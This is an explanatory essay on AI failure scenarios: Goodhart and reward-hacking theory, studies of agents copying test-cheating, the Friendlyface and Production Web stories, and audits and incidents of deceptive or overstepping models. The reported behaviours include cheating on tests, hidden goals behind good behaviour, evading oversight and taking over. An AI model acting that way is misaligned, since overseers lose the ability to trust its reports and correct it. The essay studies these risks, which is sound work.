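When errors have heavy tails, the winning plan is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value is hardly better than average. Searching through more plans raises the winning score but tends to select a worse plan. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the two cases differ. If errors follow a bell curve, each further increase in error is much rarer than the last, so a high score is most likely to come from a fairly large error combined with a fairly large true value. With heavy tails, a high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderately large error and a moderately large value together. The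 title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the score required of a plan rises, its expected value falls back to that of a random plan. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound. The paper also studies a common safeguard, penalising a model for straying from its behaviour before training. Under heavy tails this can fail completely, because a model can behave exactly as before nearly all the time, very occasionally do something with an extremely high score, and incur almost no penalty.

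They then tested two small open reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, and found scores consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but earlier experiments had shown small reward models going wrong under heavy optimisation anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because value and error are not independent.

For Christiano's story, it matters more whether a measure's errors depend on a plan's true value than whether they are heavy-tailed. A satisfaction rating capped at 10 can't have an enormous error, but it can still be wrong about the plans a search selects. To adapt an example from Kwa and colleagues, suppose a measure is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for middling ones, those worth between −1 and 1. It is right on average at every level of quality. Yet a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a middling plan with a lucky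 error, because plans truly worth 8 are too rare for the search to find. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* criticized the assumption of independence on related grounds, arguing that an expert's opinion of a proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains manipulation too clever for the expert to notice. In the automated economy, the plans whose scores are furthest from the truth are the ones that interfere with the scoring.

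### Why the measure can't simply be improved

Perhaps, then, people should look for a measure that is incomplete but safe, so that raising it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a measure exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare reward functions, which assign numbers to what a system does, by how they rank policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a developer can use one as a stand-in for the other without the risk that raising one will lower the other.

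Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom seems safe, though, because no choice of rooms can raise that count while lowering the total number of clean rooms.

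This no longer holds once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9. Yet the owner gets one clean room from the first and 1.9 on average from the second. The reward was safe only because it gave some very different policies exactly the same score, and a small change in probability is enough to make the worse policy score higher.

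Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions by chance), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A safe proxy must therefore rank policies exactly as people would, or else value them all equally. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't help.

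The definition is very strict because it counts any disagreement, however small and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, though its reward would rank that badly too. They also point out that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Useful proxies do exist if a system can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that last result. It also extends the impossibility result to systems that plan using a flawed model of their surroundings, but without a comparable guarantee for finite lists.

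So the theorem doesn't show how likely Christiano's ending is. It does show that his engineers could not have relied on picking a cleverer measure and then letting the machines optimise it as hard as they liked. Skalse and colleagues conclude that protection has to come from limiting what the system can do or how hard it optimises, and in the story competition gradually removes those limits.

### How cheating spreads among agents

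By late 2026, researchers could observe the early stages of this story in the laboratory. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models; most of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

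Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file showing their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents working alone read a single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

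Removing the label reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" mark may work as permission, and that the teammate's code also shows how to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped if they arrived before the system accepted a cheat. Once the system had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

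In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. The habit did not always last. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of those who had met an accepted cheat on the first one broke the rule again, against 32% of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

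Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Its training may partly explain this, though Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a recent OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary offices.

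*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked together on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had clear instructions not to cheat, and they wrote their proofs in Lean so that a program could check them automatically. Nobody planted a cheat, but one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivial to prove. The checker accepted the result and automatically added it to a shared library, where other agents found it.

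According to timings that Import AI (2026) quotes from the paper, the agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour, then "solved" the remaining 34 in the 27 minutes after the discovery. Anyone following the total would have seen excellent progress and a perfect score at the end.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. Some examined suspicious proofs, warned the others, filed complaints and proposed repairs. Christiano's story has watchdogs too, but they fail because people can no longer tell true warnings from false ones. In DeepMind's case, a person could read the complaint, open the proof and see that the symbols had changed.

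Checking the AI that did the checking was harder in the OpenAI incident, when around 1,200 agents cooperated in cheating on their tests. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found it unreliable. They did not notice it lying, but said they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but did not expect that to remain true.

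This is the closest anyone has come to the stage where people can learn what a machine did only by asking another machine. It was one investigation under time pressure, and the investigators knew what they were missing. In the laboratory studies, anyone who looked could see the cheating. None of this evidence covers the last part of the story, in which nobody outside the system can check what it does.

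### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

The first part of *What failure looks like* ends with humanity spreading through the stars while its values have become one weak force among many. Some readers took this to mean that nothing violent happens. Shulman objected that Christiano's wording had misled them, since machines in such a world would end up controlling every significant army. Christiano agreed that robots would then take over, perhaps within about a year, and called the sentence about the stars the most misleading. He had focused on the period before the takeover because he thought it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. Permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that allows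 for the chance of success. If people failed as badly as possible, he would expect nearly all of the future's potential to be lost.

A serious objection is that machines going wrong in many unconnected ways would not together cause extinction. Some communities barely use modern technology and would survive its collapse, and civilisations have recovered from collapses before. In a world like Christiano's, each AI system runs a small part of the economy, and companies introduce these systems years apart and for different purposes. If an automated factory starts using up the oxygen, an automated newspaper can report it, lawyers can sue, and politicians have time to ban that use of AI. On this view, the right remedy is ordinary regulation, applied wherever a system does harm. Solving alignment might even add to the danger by making people willing to put AI in charge of more.

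This works well against the failures in the early chapters, which are visible and local. It works less well later, because the newspaper, the court and the regulator all depend on the same sensors and on AI systems that learned to prevent reports of trouble. Systems with quite different purposes could then fail together without coordinating, because they make the same kind of error.

But Christiano doesn't explain how the failure becomes complete. A rival factory's system would gain by exposing a system that tampers with its own cameras, and about a quarter of DeepMind's agents exposed other agents without any such advantage. For the reports to stay perfect, every system that could reveal the truth must get more reward for staying silent, even while machines destroy sensors and kill people. Either the machines would have to coordinate, or all the instruments would have to be on a single network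 that the machines could corrupt at once, and the story doesn't show how either would come about.

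## Friendlyface, the personal assistant everyone comes to depend on

"A Friendly Face" has only one AI system, so the story doesn't have to explain how thousands of separate systems could fail together. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers collaborate on AI risk research, wrote it in 2023 and set it in 2026. By the end, the assistant is advising both its millions of users and the company that should be supervising it.

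A company called MegaAI has trained a model that outperforms human experts on most tests of intelligence. It wants to sell something more useful than a chatbot, so it turns the model into an adviser called Friendlyface. Friendlyface writes messages, books flights, filters out fake news and notices early symptoms of disease. It also offers unsolicited advice on anything from careers to leaking taps. It always asks the user to confirm before it acts. It can write almost any program but is not allowed to run one by itself.

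During training, three other AI systems judge every decision Friendlyface proposes. The first predicts whether a court would find the decision lawful, the second whether a good doctor or psychologist would call it healthy for the user, and the third whether the user will be glad of it in hindsight. MegaAI also trains Friendlyface to discourage people from relying on it too much.

Testers adore Friendlyface. The safety team tries hard to provoke harmful behaviour and can't, but declares the system unsafe anyway, because Friendlyface can detect that it is being tested and a system with a harmful goal would behave well until after its release. Then a free assistant starts to attract users, and rumours spread that a major competitor is about to launch one too. Management gives the safety team four weeks to prove that Friendlyface is deceiving them. The team works through weekends but finds nothing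 conclusive, so MegaAI releases Friendlyface to a first group of customers. The head of the team resigns and warns the public. A lawsuit to stop the launch fails because MegaAI has obeyed every consumer protection law.

Customers are delighted, and one says Friendlyface saved her marriage. The competitor rushes out its own assistant, Helpinghand, which makes so many mistakes that people call it Clumsyhand. MegaAI becomes the most valuable company in history. Then, oddly, its rivals lose data and their best people leave for MegaAI. A magazine finds some evidence that Friendlyface is responsible, but another report accuses one of the magazine's reporters of taking a competitor's money, and the story fades.

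At MegaAI, the safety team keeps finding mild signs of deception. Only two executives attend the team's emergency meeting. The next day, the company fires the team's new head, citing documents that allegedly show secret dealings with competitors.

Even the directors are uneasy. At a retreat where they have banned electronic devices, the finance chief admits that Friendlyface writes her emails. Every morning she reads them and says "send", sometimes without knowing who they are for or why they are needed. "I just know it will work out fine," she says. "And it always does." The chief executive replies that revenues are soaring. The finance chief later leaves to look for a job where she can make decisions, but doesn't find one.

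A year after the launch, the board follows suggestions from Friendlyface that read like commands. MegaAI is building far more data centres and automated factories than its services need, and neither its managers nor the public know why. American officials worry about the company's power but would rather have it in the United States than in China. Friendlyface now controls access to people's devices and bank accounts, and it talks most opponents out of resisting before they start. It arranges for the stubborn ones to lose their jobs, go to prison or die in faked accidents. Everyone else enjoys a brief period of comfort and world peace.

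The story stops there, before anyone learns what Friendlyface wants. The authors chose not to describe the end in gruesome detail, though they believe the scenario would lead to human extinction. They offer it as an example rather than a prediction, and admit that they drastically simplified how companies make decisions. After a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the vignettes workshop, they lengthened the directors' conversation in the mountains. They also state four assumptions, none of which they consider certain:

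- Models of the kind that existed in 2023 can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability in every field, by growing larger.
- No major obstacle appears on the way, so existing or slightly better hardware and the available data are enough.
- Governments don't regulate AI effectively before AGI arrives.
- Nobody pauses or holds back, and companies go on competing as intensely as before.

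In this story, people delegate so much that they can no longer supervise the assistant, and the assistant has a hidden goal. Either problem could happen without the other. MegaAI's board would still be helpless if Friendlyface were honest, but there might be no catastrophe. If nobody depended on Friendlyface, its owners could switch it off at the first sign of trouble.

### Why the finance chief stops checking

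It is sensible for the finance chief to stop checking Friendlyface's emails. Suppose one in every 1,000 contains a mistake that takes her an hour to put right, and that checking an email properly takes a minute. She would then spend 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, on checking to save one hour of corrections.

Each good result also makes the assistant look more reliable and makes working things out alone seem less worthwhile, so the finance chief delegates more and practises less. After some months she knows so little about the company's correspondence that a minute is no longer enough to check an email, and she might not recognise a mistake if she saw one. Friendlyface still asks for her permission every time, as MegaAI designed it to, but her permission no longer works as a safeguard.

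People have always delegated, and most drivers who follow satellite navigation and patients who follow their doctors are better off for it. But a navigation system takes over one skill, whereas an assistant like Friendlyface can take over deciding what to do next in almost any part of life. A driver who ends up in the wrong town also learns that the navigation can be wrong. The finance chief never gets that kind of lesson, because her emails always work out.

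Her calculation is also flawed because it treats mistakes as accidents that are no more likely in an important email than in a trivial one. An assistant with a hidden goal would send 999 perfect emails and put the harmful one where it mattered most. Until then, she would see no difference between it and an honest assistant.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Real users already hand over some personal decisions to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One of their examples is a person who cares about a forest but is short of time, and asks an AI to write a public comment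 about plans to clear it. If the comment doesn't express the person's real position, they have acted against their values even though they understand the facts.

A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked at the time, published these rates for severe cases:

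| What the AI may distort | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it might seriously distort somebody's beliefs.

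Some of these users resemble the finance chief. They asked Claude to write their romantic messages, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent the messages more or less unchanged and came back for more. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, users seemed severely dependent on the AI. One summary of such conversations includes the question "should I shower or eat first". Most of these people asked Claude what to do without any pressure from it, and they seldom objected to what it told them.

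In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had gone on to act against their own values or judgement, and some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

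This is useful evidence about Friendlyface's third judge. MegaAI was right to ask what users would think in hindsight, because their immediate reaction can reward advice they later regret. But hindsight doesn't help if the advice has changed what the user believes. For example, a man may be grateful for years to an AI that persuaded him his colleagues were spying on him.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and is used to train assistants. They gave it 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training with such a model wouldn't necessarily create a Friendlyface, but it wouldn't reliably prevent one.

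The study has serious limits as a test of the story. The researchers looked at each conversation separately rather than following people over time, so they can't say whether good advice makes people delegate more. Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Signs of actual harm were rare, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

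The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human rater's in more than 95% of cases, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The sample also includes only consumer conversations with Claude, so it is of little use for understanding agents that act by themselves or executives who use AI at work.

The definition also doesn't fully fit the story. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or a lost skill as disempowerment in itself. The finance chief might not meet their definition as long as her emails express what she would have wanted. Friendlyface gains its power by being right, whereas most of the harm the researchers describe comes from flattery and false certainty.

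Their study's discussion of work is closer to the story. They expect that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Such teams could win because they are efficient, even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. In the mountains, the chief executive tells the finance chief that any office clerk could do her job with Friendlyface's help. The finance chief can go back to writing her own emails, but the company can then replace her with someone who lets Friendlyface write them.

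### How a system could acquire a hidden goal

At the emergency meeting, the safety team tries to explain why a perfect record doesn't reassure them. The chief compliance officer asks whether Friendlyface is like a teenage daughter who behaves nicely only while a parent is watching. The team says yes, in a way, and bases its explanation on a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

Training repeatedly adjusts a model to make it more likely to do what the judges approve of. The judges see what Friendlyface proposes but not why. Suppose that early in training it picks up an aim that usually earns approval, such as finding out as much as possible about its user. As it becomes more capable, it works out that it is an AI system in training and that developers retrain systems that misbehave. From then on, it can best protect its aim by giving the judges exactly what they want. Its scores become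 perfect, so training has no error to correct and the aim survives.

This argument has a weak point in the middle. The aim has to last until the model understands its situation well enough to protect that aim, and meanwhile training is pushing the model towards approved behaviour. A model that simply wants to help would also get perfect scores, and it wouldn't need to work out each time how helping now might serve another goal later. Training might favour it for being simpler. Supporters of the argument reply that there are vastly more goals a model could hide behind good behaviour than its makers would be happy with. But counting the possible goals doesn't show which of them training is likely to produce.

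In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI catastrophe, used the cyclist Lance Armstrong to explain why developers might not be able to tell these models apart. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row while the authorities caught many of his competitors taking performance-enhancing drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had taken them too and had run an exceptionally sophisticated operation to hide it. Fewer failed drug tests can mean that cyclists have stopped cheating or that they have become better at hiding it. Developers face the same uncertainty if they punish an AI system whenever they catch it lying and then catch it less often.

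Shakespeare's King Lear has a different problem, because he needs to know how his daughters will behave after he gives up the throne but can only observe them while he is king. He gives his kingdom to the two who flatter him, and learns what they think of him only when he no longer has any power.

Better testing can help with Armstrong's case, but only if Friendlyface sometimes mistakes a test for real life. Suppose the safety team starts with a 10% estimate that Friendlyface has a hidden goal. If Friendlyface recognises every test, the estimate should still be 10% after it passes a thousand of them. But suppose that, if it has a hidden goal, it mistakes one test in ten for real life and misbehaves whenever it does. Ten independent tests would then have about a 65% chance of catching it. If it passed all ten, the team could lower its estimate to under 4%, and after fifty passes to below 0.1%.

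The same tests help Lear much less. Friendlyface behaves perfectly for months after its release, even though it knows it is no longer being tested, because it is not yet powerful enough to do anything else. To catch such a system, the team would have to convince it that it could seize control and get away with it. They can't safely give it a real opportunity, and a fake one would have to fool a system that is better than they are at most things.

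### Looking for the goal itself

Developers can also examine a model's internal workings and the data it learned from. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach on a model they had deliberately trained to give answers that an automated grader would score highly, including answers that exploited the grader's faults. One supposed fault was that the grader gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its goal. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data all found the goal. The fourth team failed to find it, and could only use the model as a customer would.

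MegaAI's safety team works inside the company, so it has the kind of access that the three successful teams had, but its task is much harder. The teams in the experiment knew that somebody had tampered with the model, and the training data included documents describing the grader's faults. There would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. The model in the experiment also visibly favored chocolate in its recipes, whereas Friendlyface does nothing wrong until it is too late.

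In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its real models had a problem like this, meaning severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere and that the company didn't know about. It bases this rating on four arguments, each of which it considers strong enough only for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The first relies on experience with earlier models and the last on tests of the current ones. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If successive models were all good at passing tests, the first and last arguments would fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent or limit a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's own review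 of the risk assessment, an arrangement similar to MegaAI's in the story.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

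The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters to the story because it is a little like clearing a cyclist of doping on the grounds that he is too slow to win. The conclusion may be correct, but it has to be checked again whenever he gets faster.

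Even misbehaviour that has already happened is difficult to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which had happened in January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. That search found no other case as serious, but it could only detect things a model had already done, so it could have missed a model that was still waiting to act on a hidden goal.

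People also disagree about what such incidents mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints against Anthropic. One concerns a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the configuration error and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that letter.

### Friendlyface's 2026 and the real one

The story predicted the product well. Companies started selling personal agents like Dots and Muse in 2026, and these agents ask for permission before important steps, much as Friendlyface does. The story's safety team also has real counterparts. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's carelessness. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week and felt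 forced to do so. The resemblance is only partial, because Robinson worries mostly about harms more ordinary than extinction.

The real models are much less polished than Friendlyface and make blunders that it never makes. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare cases sent emails without permission to finish a task, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

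A more serious case occurred in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried during a security test to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when investigators replayed the episode from a certain point, the model attacked in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. It often continued after learning that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The investigators also found that its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. Mythos 5 behaved badly partly because it mistook the real world for a test, which is almost the reverse of the story, where Friendlyface behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

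This is partly encouraging, because people can study and correct faults they can see. But correcting those faults can leave better-hidden ones in place, as the audits did at the bank with 1,000 automated advisers.

The story was wrong about competition. In it, MegaAI buys or outlasts nearly all its rivals within a year, but in December 2026 several real companies were still selling assistants of similar quality. A user who distrusts one assistant can ask another, which makes it harder for a single system to control what everybody believes.

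MegaAI's managers also never seriously consider a long delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against their misuse in cyberattacks. He says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. This shows that a company under pressure can wait, although the danger in that case was misuse by customers rather than goals the model itself might have.

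The story was also partly wrong about governments. In June the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for national security reasons, and the company had to suspend access to them. The supervision was brief, since the government had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but it was faster and firmer than anything officials manage in the story.

Outsiders can also see more at Anthropic than at MegaAI. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access to information as its employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes one security specialist who called this the best news of the week, and another, Jacob Krell, who objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." MegaAI's safety team had to prove that Friendlyface was dangerous, and the team answered to the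 managers who wanted to sell it. The METR researchers can at least publish their doubts, though Anthropic may remove confidential information from what they write.

In the mountains, the finance chief remarks that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed parts of the current one. This detail is easy to miss, but it may turn out to be the story's most accurate. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had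 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the main reason for thinking these systems safe is that they can't yet do enough damage, that reason weakens as they help to build more capable successors.

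## The Production Web, companies that run without people

In The Production Web, by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, the damage comes from competition between rival companies that stay in business, whereas Friendlyface can take over because its maker beats nearly every rival. Critch published The Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI-run organisations instead of a single dominant one.

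The story begins with several technology companies selling a management assistant that analyzes a customer's accounts, workflows, messages and staff relationships, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and settle some staff quarrels. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so they come under strong pressure to automate as well.

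The most automated companies reply faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. A small economy develops among them in materials, property, construction and utilities. New robotic factories that can make almost anything join them. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. One of them develops an assistant that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who have left with very generous payments.

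Everyone else enjoys a flood of cheap goods. Banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much for so little. The courts can't help because competition cases depend on whether a company harms consumers, and consumers are benefiting. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

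By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everybody's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and their work benefits people less and less. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't, until everyone has died.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production, but the company actually pursues whatever its software learned in the early boom, when engineers tuned it for productive business practices. No system in the story hides a goal or breaks out of a laboratory, and most individual steps, such as buying the software or accepting the redundancy payment, would look sensible to the people taking them.

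The ending is the least developed part of the story, as Critch gives the extinction a single sentence. Oxygen is a poor example of a resource that could run out, since burning all the world's known fossil fuels would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen in the air. Farmland is more plausible, because a company could buy it.

### The same ending with a different cast

Critch's main claim is that the disaster doesn't depend on who does what. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because different agents can fill the same roles.

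He then retells the story with different details to show that its character stays the same. In one version, companies automate their programmers first and their managers later. In another, some banks automate themselves and keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but by then a government could do it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

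The fastest version takes less than two years to reach the point of no return. A company releases free software that lets automated organisations find business deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profit. One of these organisations builds free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation. Some religious leaders call it a miracle. In the second year, three of the organisations start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one starts to expand faster than the others, all three avoid conflict by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors.

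In every version, competition removes whoever holds back. A company that insists on human managers loses its customers to another, and if a regulator shuts down the worst offender, its rivals fill the gap. Critch therefore doubts that fixing particular AI systems or companies will be enough. He points out that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it. He wants researchers to make individual systems care about human survival, but also to reduce the competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate.

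The rewritten versions explain this claim well, but they can't confirm it, because Critch chose the ending each time. He also kept the competition fierce in all of them. He could learn more by weakening the competition, for instance by having a few large countries agree on limits, and considering whether the ending still followed.

### Would it help if every company obeyed its owners?

Christiano, in whose own story an automated economy fails because machines chase flawed measures, thought Critch had left out the most important step. He argued that if each automated company really works for its shareholders, it will still automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it can, but it will then give them the proceeds, and they will spend some of the money on food and clean air. Competition therefore explains why the companies produce so much, but not why people stop receiving any of it.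 Christiano also asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would have given up its meetings with the automated chief executive. At first the directors meet it regularly to correct its course, but the meetings slow the company down, so they hold fewer. The chief executive always follows the directors' orders. It may warn that its decisions will drift away from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law makes that hard for rivals.

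Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 becomes practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about and the losses compounded, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. But the losses need not compound, because a chief executive that wanted to know what its owners thought would keep finding out and would correct earlier mistakes.

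Christiano didn't accept that the chief executive in Critch's example was almost aligned. He argued that an agent is misaligned if it takes people's things and doesn't give them back when asked, and only daily supervision could have prevented this. He saw a system that behaves well only while the board can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to the directors' deaths, as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

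Another participant suggested that the two men were imagining different meetings. If a small team can correct the AI chief executive in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and the real problem is that competition makes even a two-day delay too long. If correcting it takes as much work as training it did, it was badly misaligned all along.

They also disagreed about how much a company loses to competitors by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of their wealth and a more humane owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. He calculated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the humane owner's share of it would have fallen by about half, leaving that owner about 5,000 times richer than at the start. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a tiny fraction of such wealth, so he thought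 that companies with no interest in people would win only "very, very slowly".

Critch agreed that people would need few resources to support in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage in speed might decide which companies and countries everyone else copied. A country that wanted to preserve human values might gain influence most quickly by investing in ruthless companies, which would gradually come to dominate it. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their two countries could, when an American company that gave away its methods would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he didn't work out the example.

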